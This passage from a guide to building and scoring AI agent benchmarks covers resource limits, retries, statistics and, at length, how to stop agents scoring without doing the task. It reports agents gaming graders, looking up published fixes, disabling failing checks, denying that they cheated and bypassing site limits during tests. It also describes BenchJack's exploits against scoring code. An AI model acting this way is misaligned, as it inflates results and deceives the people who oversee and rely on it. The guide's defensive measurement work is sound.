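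The turnout shows that outsiders could use the design, but not that the tests are sound. The fourth sprint's list has 17 assessors, including all those from the first three, so the main tracks of the second phase used at most 6% of the 298. Several of the 17 are conversions of existing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench 2.0, which both had known scoring defects.

### Running many attempts at once

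A large assessment takes too long on one machine. At half an hour each, 200 attempts take one machine 100 hours, but 200 machines can finish them in half an hour plus startup time. HAL, Princeton's platform, can run attempts on hundreds of virtual machines (simulated computers rented from a cloud provider) at once. Kapoor and colleagues report that this cut their evaluations from weeks to hours. Separate machines also prevent one attempt from changing another's files or using up its memory.

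Adding machines helps less when something else limits an assessment. Lacoste and colleagues compared the hosting needs of four well-known benchmarks and found a different bottleneck in each. WebArena's websites are slow to reset, so its developers recommend running the tasks one after another. SWE-bench runs each task in a lightweight container, but downloading and building so many images overloads the disk. OSWorld needs more than 20 GB of memory for each agent. GAIA's agents use the live internet, and search quotas and the cost of model calls limit how fast they can run, so adding machines would help little.

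CUBE supports both shared environments, such as WebArena's websites, and separate ones for each task. The operator can run everything on a laptop, a commercial cloud or a university's computing cluster, for example, and can switch by changing one setting.

Sharing a server among agents saves money, but one agent's changes can spoil another's attempt, and a busy server can slow every attempt until some run out of time. Lacoste and colleagues intend a benchmark server to run dozens of tasks at once and keep a separate state for each. Where the software can't do that, the operator has to run the tasks one at a time or pay for a separate copy of the environment for each attempt. HAL's virtual machines allow such separate copies.

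### How memory and processor limits change scores

Agents that write software also run it, so a machine with more memory can change which solutions work. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* measured the effect on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The team ran the same model, harness and tasks under six resource settings, ranging from strict enforcement of the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The score was six percentage points higher with no limit than with strict enforcement. That is about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, enough to change an agent's place on many leaderboards.

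Anthropic had noticed the problem when its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Container software has two memory settings, the amount it reserves for a container and the amount at which it shuts the container down. Anthropic's system set both to the recommended figure, so it shut down any container that exceeded that figure, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

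| Resources | Attempts lost to infrastructure errors | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | Baseline |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | Within the range of chance |
| No limit | 0.5% | Six points above the baseline |

Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented most of the crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost four, so the extra resources must have helped agents solve tasks as well as preventing crashes.

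In one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of data-science packages. This worked with plenty of memory, but under a tight limit the container ran out during the installation, before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. The memory limit therefore affects which model does better, so a leaderboard that omits it gives an incomplete description of the test.

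The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each at several memory settings, and five times the normal memory raised the score by 1.54 points. The same pattern appeared in several Anthropic models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested models from other developers.

Anthropic recommends setting the shutdown limit well above the reserved amount, but low enough that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a limit of three times the recommended amount. With only a few attempts, almost any difference could be due to chance, so an author might approve a limit that makes the test much easier. Even in Anthropic's data, scores varied by almost two points across the moderate settings. The company advises readers to doubt any lead of less than three points unless the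 agents ran under matching, published conditions.

Developers' own announcements often fail that test. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), on two coding models, takes most rival scores from the rivals' release posts to avoid bias from its own evaluation set-up. This is fair in one respect, since a developer testing rival models could easily choose settings that suit its own. But the Laguna team also repaired some test environments and scoring programs before running its own models, and the rivals' published scores may come from unrepaired versions on different machines.

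### Choosing a time limit

Terminal-Bench's *Submitting to the Leaderboard* (2025) required every entry to use the default time limits. This stops entrants from raising their scores by taking extra time, but it also makes scores depend on speed. Anthropic's staff had the impression that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they didn't measure this.

In 2026, Terminal-Bench's maintainers recalibrated its resource limits with Anthropic's method. They ran the tasks with ample time, memory and processing power, then chose limits that wouldn't affect the results. Version 4.0 allows eight hours for every task, and leading models rarely or never run out of time. Other benchmarks allow much less time. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory systems help coding agents, gives the agent 50 minutes, one processor and 4 GB of memory.

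Agents can still reach limits that are generous. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 run, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 sometimes reached the time limit or the maximum response length. It used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The maintainers had not enabled a setting that allows longer responses, so some of these failures may reflect the test's configuration. Long limits are also expensive, because an agent that gets stuck can occupy a machine for eight hours. Unless the platform also reports time and cost, an agent that needs seven hours gets the same credit as one that needs ten minutes.

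A new limit makes old scores hard to compare with new ones. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers that show what operators have to do after an update. A change in the first number, such as from 3.0 to 4.0, means they must run the agents again because the tasks or resources have changed. A change in the second means they only need to rescore the agents' saved output, and a change in the third leaves existing scores valid. Rescoring is far cheaper than a new run, but operators can do it only if they kept the output.

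### Separating infrastructure failures from agent failures

An attempt can fail because the agent made a mistake or because something around it broke. Packaging the benchmark as an agent doesn't make these causes easier to tell apart. Ni and colleagues point out that traditional benchmarks can also handle problems such as timeouts.

Trashchenkov has the runner classify every failure. A dropped connection, a temporary fault at the model provider or an exhausted usage quota counts as an infrastructure failure. A poor or missing answer counts against the agent if the infrastructure was working. So does a malformed answer, such as text where the task requires a number. The scoring program has to reject a malformed answer and list the faulty fields, because crashing on one could end the whole assessment and leave the agent with an incomplete record.

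The cause of a memory failure is harder to establish. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make programs run faster, excludes runs interrupted by outside services but keeps those in which the agent caused the container to run out of memory. It scores those runs on whatever the agent had produced before the crash. This rule is reasonable if the memory limit allows short peaks in use. Under the strict enforcement in Anthropic's experiment, the same rule would have held agents responsible for crashes that a more tolerant system would have prevented.

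Infrastructure failures can also affect the assessor. The Laguna team found scoring programs that downloaded software from outside registries and could fail when those registries limited requests. A correct solution would then receive a failing score. If the runner has saved the agent's work, the operator can fix this by rescoring it, without giving the agent another attempt.

| Event | Likely cause | Suitable response |
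|---|---|---|
| The model provider has an outage | Infrastructure | Run the attempt again and record why |
| The scoring program can't download a package | Infrastructure | Rescore the saved work |
| A short peak exceeds a memory limit with no margin | Test set-up | Correct the limit and rerun every agent |
| The agent exceeds a published limit with a reasonable margin | Agent | Score what it left behind |
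| The answer has the wrong format | Agent | Fail the attempt and list the errors |
| The agent refuses the task | Agent | Fail the attempt and record the refusal |

Whether to count a failure sometimes depends on the purpose of the test. Suppose the airline company's agent relies on a model service that fails during 5% of conversations. A researcher comparing models would want to exclude those failures, but a buyer would want to count them because the airline's customers would experience them. An exhausted quota is ambiguous for a different reason. On AgentBeats, the submitter chooses the spending limit, and a wasteful agent may reach it when an efficient one would not.

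After an infrastructure failure, the operator can exclude the attempt or repeat it. Suppose an agent passes 50 of 100 tasks, fails 40 and loses 10 to network faults. Excluding the 10 gives 50/90, or 56%, but this may be too high, because long tasks are usually harder and more likely to be interrupted. Repeating them gives every agent the same set of tasks. *MemDev-Bench* repeats interrupted runs with the same configuration and applies this rule to every condition it compares. Consistency matters because a tester who investigates only a favoured agent's surprising failures will find more excuses for that agent than for its rivals.

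### How retries inflate a success rate

Repeating an attempt after the agent itself has failed changes the test. If an agent succeeds on 40% of attempts, it fails on 60%. With one retry, it fails a task only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so its reported success rate rises to 64%. In general, for an agent with success rate p and up to N attempts:

reported success rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

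| Success rate on one attempt | With one retry | With two retries |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 36% | 49% |
| 40% | 64% | 78% |
| 60% | 84% | 94% |

In best-of-N testing, the tester keeps the best of N attempts. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time and gets one retry would score 64%, outranking an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and gets none. This calculation assumes that every task has the same chance of success and that attempts are independent. An agent that always solves the same 40% of tasks and never solves the others would gain nothing from a retry. Most agents probably fall between these extremes, so retries will help some more than others.

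Best-of-N is a valid measure when a user can try several times and recognise a good result, as a programmer with reliable tests can. In the airline task, a second attempt would start with a fresh database, but if the agent had charged a real customer's card twice, trying again wouldn't reverse the extra charge.

Retrying only some kinds of failure also inflates the score. Suppose an agent passes 40% of its attempts, times out on 20% and fails the other 40% in some other way. If the runner treats every timeout as an infrastructure failure and retries it once, the agent will pass about 40% of the retries, and its score will rise from 40% to about 48%. But the agent may have caused some of those timeouts itself by repeating the same steps.

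Retries after genuine infrastructure failures don't have this problem, because they replace attempts that the agent had no fair chance to complete. If network faults spoil 10% of attempts and the agent passes 40% of the rest, it will score 36% without retries and close to 40% with them. Trashchenkov's runner reports both figures, the number of attempts, and the reason for each earlier failure, so readers can see how much of a low score came from an unreliable provider.

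Repeating a whole assessment can inflate scores in the same way. The sample leaderboard query in the AgentBeats tutorial keeps only each agent's highest pass rate. If an agent has a 40% chance of passing each of 50 tasks and its developer submits ten complete runs, the best run will have a pass rate of about 51% on average, even with no retries within a run. With only three tasks, as in the template's scenario file, the same agent would have a 73% chance of at least one perfect score in 20 runs.

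An assessor's author can reduce this advantage by showing the average of all runs or by fixing the number of runs in advance. Either rule works only if the author knows about every run. The workflow could open the pull request when the assessment starts, so that even abandoned runs would be publicly visible. Runs on a developer's own computer would still go unrecorded, so the official test would also need tasks that entrants couldn't have practised.

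## Keeping agents from scoring without doing the task

An agent that has practised on the test's own tasks may pass them without having the skill they are meant to measure. An agent may also find the answers during the test or interfere with the scoring. Researchers call the last two reward hacking or cheating, whether or not the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### How an agent can get an unearned score

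If the airline tasks and their correct final bookings have been on a public website for a year, a model trained on that website may have memorised that Ana Ruiz should end up on the flight that costs $80 more. This is called training contamination. The usual sign is a higher score on the public tasks than on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. Assessors can avoid this by using tasks that the developer could not have included in the training data.

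A model that has never seen the tasks can still find the answers during the run, through a web search or in a file the task's author left in the environment. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this "solution contamination". It can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model's training data. The trajectory may show the agent opening a page of solutions or submitting an answer it did nothing to derive. To prevent this, the author has to remove the answers from the environment, and the runner has to restrict network access.

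An agent can also satisfy the scoring program without completing the task, which CAISI calls grader gaming. For example, a coding agent may write a program that only returns the values the tests expect. The program passes the visible tests but fails tests the agent hasn't seen. Assessors can counter this by adding hidden checks and computing the score where the agent can't change anything.

### The BenchJack audit

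Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, looked for ways to pass ten popular agent benchmarks without doing the tasks. Their tool, BenchJack, has a coding agent audit each benchmark. The agent works out how the benchmark runs and where the scoring code handles material that an assessee controls. It then searches for flaws and builds an exploit, a scripted agent designed to get the highest possible score without solving anything. The exploit must follow the benchmark's official procedure and use only information and actions available to a real assessee. The exploit is a hostile version of the do-nothing agent that authors use to check an assessor.

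BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and produced a working exploit for each benchmark. The exploits got near-perfect scores on all but AgentBench, whose tasks are so varied that one exploit couldn't cover 90% of them.

The number of flaws is a poor measure of how easy a benchmark is to game, because one flaw in shared scoring code can matter more than dozens in single tasks. Most flaws affected either a single task or the whole benchmark. The table describes the audit's eight classes of flaw, with a general fix for each. The last column lists the benchmarks in which each class of flaw was mainly responsible for the exploit. Some benchmarks had two such flaws.

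| Class | Design fault | Fix | Main flaw in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the scoring program share an environment | Score the finished work in a separate, clean environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference answers | Keep the answers where only the assessor can read them | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
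| Remote code execution | The scoring program runs the agent's data as code | Read the data as plain values, and run submitted programs in their own sandbox | NetArena, AgentBench |
| Prompt injection | A model judge can mistake submitted text for instructions | Mark off the submitted text, and use code for checks that need no judgement | None |
| Weak string matching | Certain keywords are enough to pass | Require a fixed answer format and compare values | WebArena |
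| Gaps in the scoring logic | An easier condition earns full credit | Try the rule on wrong and empty work | MLE-Bench |
| Trusting untrusted output | The score depends on a result that the agent can alter | Work out the result outside the agent's environment | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has access that the task doesn't require | Grant only the access that the task needs | None |

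SWE-bench Verified's scoring program restores the official test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But the program accepts the test results from a container that still has the agent's other changes, which could include code that fakes a pass.

### What repairs achieved

Wang, Li and colleagues then had a coding agent repair the benchmarks and ran BenchJack again. Almost all the repairs stopped the original exploit. But when BenchJack looked for a new one, the share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. The benchmarks that were hard to repair had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the scoring program in the same process, and small changes to the code couldn't separate the two.

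The team continued with AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro, the four benchmarks on which the first repair had worked well. Within three rounds of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks fell from near 100% to under 10%, and it reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The team describes these four as free of fatal design flaws. Because it chose them for how well the first repair worked, their results don't predict how well repairs would work on a typical benchmark.

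Even if the exploitable share falls to zero, a different attacker might find exploits that BenchJack missed. An author who tries this method should also rerun the scripted agent that does each task correctly, because a repair that made every attempt fail would bring the share to zero too.

### Evidence that agents have done it

A working exploit proves that someone could game a benchmark, but not that any agent on its leaderboard did. A tester has to read the agents' trajectories to find out whether any of them did.

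Kapoor and colleagues searched HAL's agent transcripts for this behavior using Docent, a language-model search tool. Their main analysis covered 1,634 transcripts from three benchmarks, and they checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. On AssistantBench, which sets web research tasks, they found eight cases where an agent had found the official answer in either the published dataset or a research paper. On two scientific benchmarks, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

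Kapoor's team also found a leak that no agent had caused. HAL had included a harness from τ-bench's official repository that shows the model worked examples before each task, and some of those examples were actual benchmark tasks. The team discovered this only after running the evaluation and threw out the harness's results. The effect resembles training contamination, but this kind of leak is easier to confirm because the examples are visible in the prompt.

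CAISI searched its own older logs and published its counts in late 2025. On the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench, it found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved a challenge by finding the solution online, and one where the earlier o3 had. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the code. Another OpenAI model, o4-mini, passed five with changes that satisfied the tests but wouldn't have worked as real repairs. In one of these, it disabled the failing check without fixing the cause.

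Five successful attempts to cheat in 498 tasks add one percentage point to a score. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in CAISI's Cybench comparison tried at least once to guess the secret string that proves a challenge is solved, and none guessed correctly. A benchmark's scores can therefore be nearly right even if agents often try to cheat, as long as its defences work.

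### How often 2026 models attempt it

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, which covers cybersecurity tasks with explicit rules. A language model read each trajectory and flagged any action that broke the rules or went outside the task. All five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat on some tasks. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the monitoring model may miss some attempts. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more often, and AISI suggests that training methods have a large influence.

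These rates count attempts to cheat. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it knows of no successful cheating in the results it has reported.

Agents can often score without doing the task when the answers are easy to reach. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited Anthropic's Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, and Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the published fix. When Cursor closed off the projects' later history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, according to the website gmagazine.

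The 63% figure overstates how much the model depended on retrieval. Of the 731 runs audited, about 637 succeeded, and about 400 of those retrieved the fix. Under the restrictions, about 103 fewer runs succeeded. Even if all the lost successes had relied on retrieval, the model needed the published fix in about a quarter of the cases where it used one. Some of the drop may also have causes unrelated to retrieval, such as an agent being unable to install software. Cursor has its own coding model, so it benefits when a rival's score looks inflated, but other testers can repeat the comparison.

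*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what models do when there is no answer to find. The 20 tasks came from Linux and two other large open-source projects. Gui blocked the network, removed every later version of the code, and let the agents read files but not edit them. Each model attempted each task three times. Nearly every model looked for the answer on some tasks, starting with the project's history and sometimes searching the rest of the machine. The only two tasks on which no model looked for the answer were trivial: correcting an email address in a copyright notice and adding a file-type label.

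Some of the behaviour Gui counts could be ordinary work. An agent may list the installed libraries to look for a leaked answer or to understand how the project is structured, and Gui accepts the innocent explanation for one task about a faulty build system. Gui also argues that models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked answers. That is plausible, but Gui didn't compare models trained with and without such leaks.

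Claude Opus 4.8 made no clear attempts to cheat in Gui's test, and Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have the problem. Cursor's result for the same model is strong evidence against that conclusion. The results may differ because Cursor's agent could reach published fixes, while Gui's could reach none and was only allowed to read. Gui also counts routine browsing of a project's history as honest. A model that behaves well in a sealed environment may still look up answers when it can reach them.

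In August 2026, the evaluation group METR concluded that agents involved in a security incident at OpenAI had mainly been trying to learn how their scoring program worked, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

### Scoring outside the assessee's reach

Trashchenkov argues that telling an agent not to read the answers is not a safeguard, because the agent can disobey. In the electrical-engineering benchmark, the runner removes the answer key and the scoring code from each task before the agent receives it. The agent works in a sandbox where it cannot reach the benchmark's files, and it returns a structured answer. The scoring program recalculates the engineering quantities from that answer and ignores the agent's written explanation, so persuasive prose can't raise the score.

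Software is harder to score this way because the tests have to run the agent's work. *Truthgate* (2026) points out that SWE-bench runs its tests on the same repository that the agent was free to change. Copying only the finished code to a clean machine removes most of the agent's influence. Having a separate program send inputs to the submitted software and judge the outputs is safer still, because nothing inside the submission then reports its own result.

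Scoring an agent's work on a clean machine makes the test less realistic when setting up the machine is part of the job. If an agent correctly installs a database and leaves it running, that work would be lost in the move to the clean machine. The test's author can let the agent list what to carry over, but each addition gives the agent another way to influence the scoring.

Hidden tests can catch work that passes only the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents a written specification and visible tests that check each feature separately. Its hidden tests combined the same features, as a real user would. Every frontier agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but gaps remained between visible and hidden scores, and smaller models had larger gaps. *SpecBench* uses this gap to measure reward hacking. However, an honest agent that writes each feature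 correctly but combines them badly would also have a gap, so assessors still need trajectories to tell reward hacking from honest mistakes.

Assessors can also include a few tasks that no agent can pass honestly, so that any pass is a sign of gaming. *Truthgate* describes ImpossibleBench, which creates such tasks by altering coding tasks. Frontier models often passed them. Assessors have to keep these tasks out of the main score, and running them takes time and money without measuring the skill being tested.

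Hidden checks also make a benchmark less open, so a submitter who fails one can't see why and can't easily challenge a grading mistake. The benchmark's author should test only what the instructions ask for and publish the hidden checks when the benchmark is retired.

### Open and sealed versions

A benchmark can have a public version for development and a private one for official scores. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) describes both for a test on electricity networks. In the open version, anyone can download the cases and run the scoring program. In the sealed version, an operator hosts the scoring separately and hides the answers, the test seeds and the evaluator's code. A third version, the stress regime, repeats either of the others with different cases or altered prompts to see whether the results hold.

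In one trial, an agent looked for the most dangerous pairs of power-line failures in a small network. It could test only 80 of the 1,035 possible pairs before submitting 20. One of the scores counts a dangerous pair only if the agent both tested and submitted it, so an agent that memorised or guessed the right list would get no credit on this score without doing the tests. The disadvantage is that an agent that found the right answer by sound reasoning alone would get no credit either.

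Sealed tasks need to be as sound as public ones, even though outsiders can't inspect them. Trashchenkov's generator keeps a task with new numbers only if a reference program can still solve it, the evaluator accepts that solution, and no small change to the solution scores higher. In the reference evaluation, agents scored about the same on public and hidden cases, so there was no sign that they had memorised the public ones. But the hidden cases are the same kind of problem with new numbers. A developer could train an agent on thousands of practice cases generated from the public program, and the hidden cases wouldn't test whether it could solve other kinds of problems.

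Hidden tasks also become less secret with use. An assessee has to receive a task to attempt it, so a company that hosts its own agent could keep a copy. The model provider may receive the task as well. An operator can reduce this risk by running the agent on its own machines and replacing the tasks regularly, but the first measure makes it harder to test private products and the second makes it harder to compare scores from different years.

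### Restricting the network

Cutting off the internet stops most answer look-ups, but it also takes away tools that real workers use. In CAISI's tests, agents used the internet mostly to install software, and on security tasks they also consulted documentation. CAISI decided to run coding evaluations fully offline, according to its guidance on preventing cheating. Its security evaluations allow software installation and access to a short list of approved websites.

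Allowing only approved sites is more secure than blocking specific ones. For SWE-bench Pro, CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses and hid each project's original history until scoring, but it warns that these measures may not be comprehensive. Copies of the code may exist on other sites, and the hidden history remains in the agent's container. Where possible, it is safer to delete the history or store it elsewhere until the agent has finished.

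An agent that depends on a commercial model can't be cut off from the internet completely, because every call to the model goes over the network. Some providers run web search on their own servers, so the agent could still get published answers through the one permitted connection. To prevent this, the tester has to control the settings of the model calls, which an A2A assessor can't see.

Live web access can also affect people outside the test. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended live access for internal evaluations in October 2026 after Claude submitted real forms and worked around site restrictions. Testers can instead give agents copies of websites, as WebArena does, but these copies gradually become outdated and never include everything on the real web.

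Testers should publish their network settings, because differences in those settings can make scores on the same benchmark incomparable. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without. It discovered the difference by reading their transcripts, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly say whether to allow access.

### Reviewing trajectories

Restrictions block only the shortcuts their designers anticipated. Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* describes how the company, which develops coding models, became suspicious when its model's score jumped on SWE-bench Pro but not on other benchmarks. The agent had been finding solutions in the projects' history. Poolside removed the history, then reviewed samples of the agent's work and found other ways it had gamed the benchmark, some of which Poolside couldn't prevent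 by fixing the benchmark.

Reading every trajectory by hand is too slow for a large test, so assessors use language models to flag suspicious ones. CAISI started with deliberately oversensitive reviewing models and refined their instructions after checking the results by hand. The models were more reliable when given the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. CAISI also combines the verdicts of several models. Cursor's audit didn't tell the reviewing model whether a run had passed, so the result couldn't influence the verdict.

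In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting reward hacking in unambiguous cases. But when cheating is rare, even a good judge's flags include many false alarms. Suppose 5 of 500 attempts involve cheating. A judge that catches all five and wrongly flags 2% of the honest attempts will flag about 15 attempts, of which about 10 are honest. A person should therefore check flagged attempts before anyone disqualifies an agent.

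Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. In AISI's experiments, models didn't consistently admit to cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. The reviewer should rely on a record of the agent's actions made by the runner, not by the agent.

The rules also have to be clear enough to apply. CAISI's instructions for Cybench originally didn't tell models not to look up solutions. Its instructions for CVE-Bench, a test on known software flaws, were too broad. They banned looking up any additional information, even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the software's source code. CAISI rewrote both sets. It recommends discarding the affected attempts when violations are rare, and automatically marking those attempts as failures when violations are common.

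Publishing logs of agents' runs lets outsiders check their scores. For example, SWE-bench's public logs let other researchers assess how the leaked project history had affected its leaderboard. When tasks must stay hidden, CAISI suggests publishing logs for only a representative subset of them.

### Whether a separate assessor is isolated

Agentified assessment removes one common design fault because the scoring code no longer has to share a process with the agent it scores. Messages in a fixed format are also easier to check than everything an agent might have changed in a shared container.

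A2A specifies only how the assessor and assessee communicate. It doesn't stop an assessee from opening a shared folder, reaching the assessor's files over the network or searching the web. The runner has to prevent this by giving each program its own files and allowing the assessee to contact only the assessor, the permitted tools and its model provider. If the submitter hosts the assessee elsewhere, the runner can't control what the assessee does between messages, so the test has to rely on new tasks and on results that the assessor can check for itself.

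Isolation also fails if the assessor handles messages carelessly. Wang, Li and colleagues note that a scoring program on a remote server is still at risk if it runs submitted data as code. Their audit found this flaw in NetArena, which also has an AgentBeats leaderboard. The AgentBeats version would share the flaw if it uses the same scoring code without further protection. Similarly, a model judge that reads an A2A message can treat part of it as instructions, even if the judge and the agent run on separate machines.

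In the airline task, the assessee should be able to change bookings only through the booking tools. If the author also supplied a general-purpose database tool, the assessee might be able to read the expected result or alter the record of charges. Both actions would be valid tool calls, so neither protocol would prevent them.

An author can test the boundary with another scripted assessee that tries to read a harmless marker file stored with the assessor, contact a blocked address, and send a malformed answer. The runner should refuse the first two actions, and the assessor should record the third as a failed attempt. Submitters can edit the workflow on AgentBeats, so the author would also need to confirm that the official run used the same settings as this test.

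## Reporting a result

LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) attributes the gap to the different programs that ran the exam. An agent's score also depends on its harness, tools, limits and any simulated user, so a percentage alone is even harder to interpret.

### What official guidance asks for

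The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft guide to automated benchmark tests on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide covers agents as well as language models, and one of its three parts is about analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises testers to quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each task as well as totals, release transcripts, and qualify their claims. CAISI, the part of NIST that wrote the draft, has since become the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

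The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes from nine countries and the European Union, completed its own guide, *Best Practice* (2026), in July. Under the guide, testers should record the model's version, the company that served it, the exact version of the testing code, and all settings and prompts. They should also keep full logs for the model under test and any model judge, and label each run as debugging, development or final. The guide formally excludes agent tests but states that its practices apply to many of them. Anyone testing an agent also has to record the harness, tools, network rules, machine and limits.

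*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), also recommends that testers state the purpose of the test and disclose any relationship with the developer.

### What published results leave out

Batzner and colleagues designed a common format for results, with one file per run. The file records who produced the result, which model they tested, how they accessed it, what settings they used, and the scores. A companion file can hold the prompt, output and score for each task, along with any tool calls an agent made. The format also records whether a higher score is better, since 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language but poor on a coding test.

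By May 2026, the team's database held results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks, collected from 31 reporting formats. Nearly all the results included the model's name, but 98% either omitted the service or software that ran it or listed it as unknown. With each format weighted equally, 23% of results included the temperature setting.

The record of a result should include the number of attempts, as one entry in the EvalEval Coalition's *Every Eval Ever Datastore* shows. Arcadia Impact, listed as a third party, tested the model Grok 2 on GAIA, a set of research questions, with version 0.3.87 of the Inspect framework. The accuracy was 0.03846, which could mean one success in 26 attempts or ten in 260, and the larger sample would be much stronger evidence.

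The database accepts incomplete records because a stricter rule would exclude most existing results. Contributors omit unknown settings or mark them as unknown rather than filling in a default. Nobody edits a record once the database accepts it. Contributors publish corrections and retractions separately, so both LLaMA scores remain in the database, each with its own settings.

Saved outputs can also expose faults that a summary would not reveal. Batzner and colleagues reran some published tests and compared the new answers with the originals one by one. On one reasoning test, the official outputs from Pythia, an open model, were empty and scored zero because of a fault in how the original testers served the model. The new run produced text and scored slightly above zero. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that testers should routinely publish the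 response to every test item, and presents an archive of 10 million such responses.

### Average success, pass@k and pass^k

When an agent attempts each task several times, a tester can summarise the results in at least three ways. Average success is the share of all attempts that pass. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over the tasks. Pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", is the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged in the same way. If p is the agent's chance of passing a particular task on one attempt, and attempts are independent, then:

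average success = mean of p

pass@k = mean of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = mean of p^k

Two hypothetical agents both pass 60% of tasks on average. The erratic agent has a 60% chance of passing each task. The steady agent always passes the same half of the tasks and has a 20% chance of passing each of the others.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| pass@4 | 97% | 80% |
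| pass^4 | 13% | 50% |

The erratic agent is better for a programmer who can keep the best of four attempts, but the steady agent is better for an airline, where four customers with the same request all expect the right booking. The airline could also find out which requests the steady agent handles badly and send those to staff, which wouldn't work with the erratic agent because it might fail on any request.

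Researchers at Princeton University make the same argument based on tests of 14 models, in which they ran each task five times. They add that an agent with 90% accuracy may be good enough to assist a person but not to work alone.

A reader can't calculate pass^4 from the average. Raising 60% to the fourth power gives 13%, which is correct for the erratic agent but far too low for the steady one. The calculation requires results for each task. If an agent passes 6 of 8 attempts at a task, the obvious method is to raise 6/8 to the fourth power, which gives 32%, but this method overestimates pass^4 on average. A better method is to count the possible groups of four attempts and calculate the share that contain only passes, which here is 15 of 70, or 21%. The tester repeats this for each task and averages the results.

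The value of k also has to appear beside the score. With eight attempts instead of four, the erratic agent's score would fall from 13% to under 2%, while the steady agent's would stay at 50%.

### How much chance affects one score

The standard error measures how far a score typically lands from its long-run average because of chance. For n independent attempts with success rate p:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

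If the erratic agent attempts 50 tasks once each, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 50), or 6.9 percentage points. About 95% of its runs would score within two standard errors of 60%, or between 46% and 74%. In a similar example from ISED, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. ISED recommends publishing such an interval with almost every result.

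The right standard error depends on what the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical methods for AI tests, cautions that common ways of reporting benchmarks can conflate different notions of performance. A developer may want to know how much the score would change if the agent repeated the same tasks. A buyer usually wants to know how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind, so the standard error should also include the random variation from the choice of tasks.

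For the steady agent, these two standard errors are quite different. It always passes half the tasks, so only the other half can change the score when it repeats the test. With 50 new tasks, the number of easy ones would vary too.

| Agent and number of attempts | Standard error on the same 50 tasks | Standard error on 50 new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Erratic, one attempt per task | 6.9 points | 6.9 points |
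| Steady, one attempt per task | 4.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Erratic, four attempts per task | 3.5 points | 3.5 points |
| Steady, four attempts per task | 2.0 points | 6.0 points |

Running each task four times costs four times as much as running it once, but it barely improves the estimate of how the steady agent would do on new tasks. Adding more tasks would help much more. A tester who treats the 200 attempts as 200 separate tasks would report a standard error of 3.5 points for the steady agent, rather than the 6.0 that a buyer needs to know.

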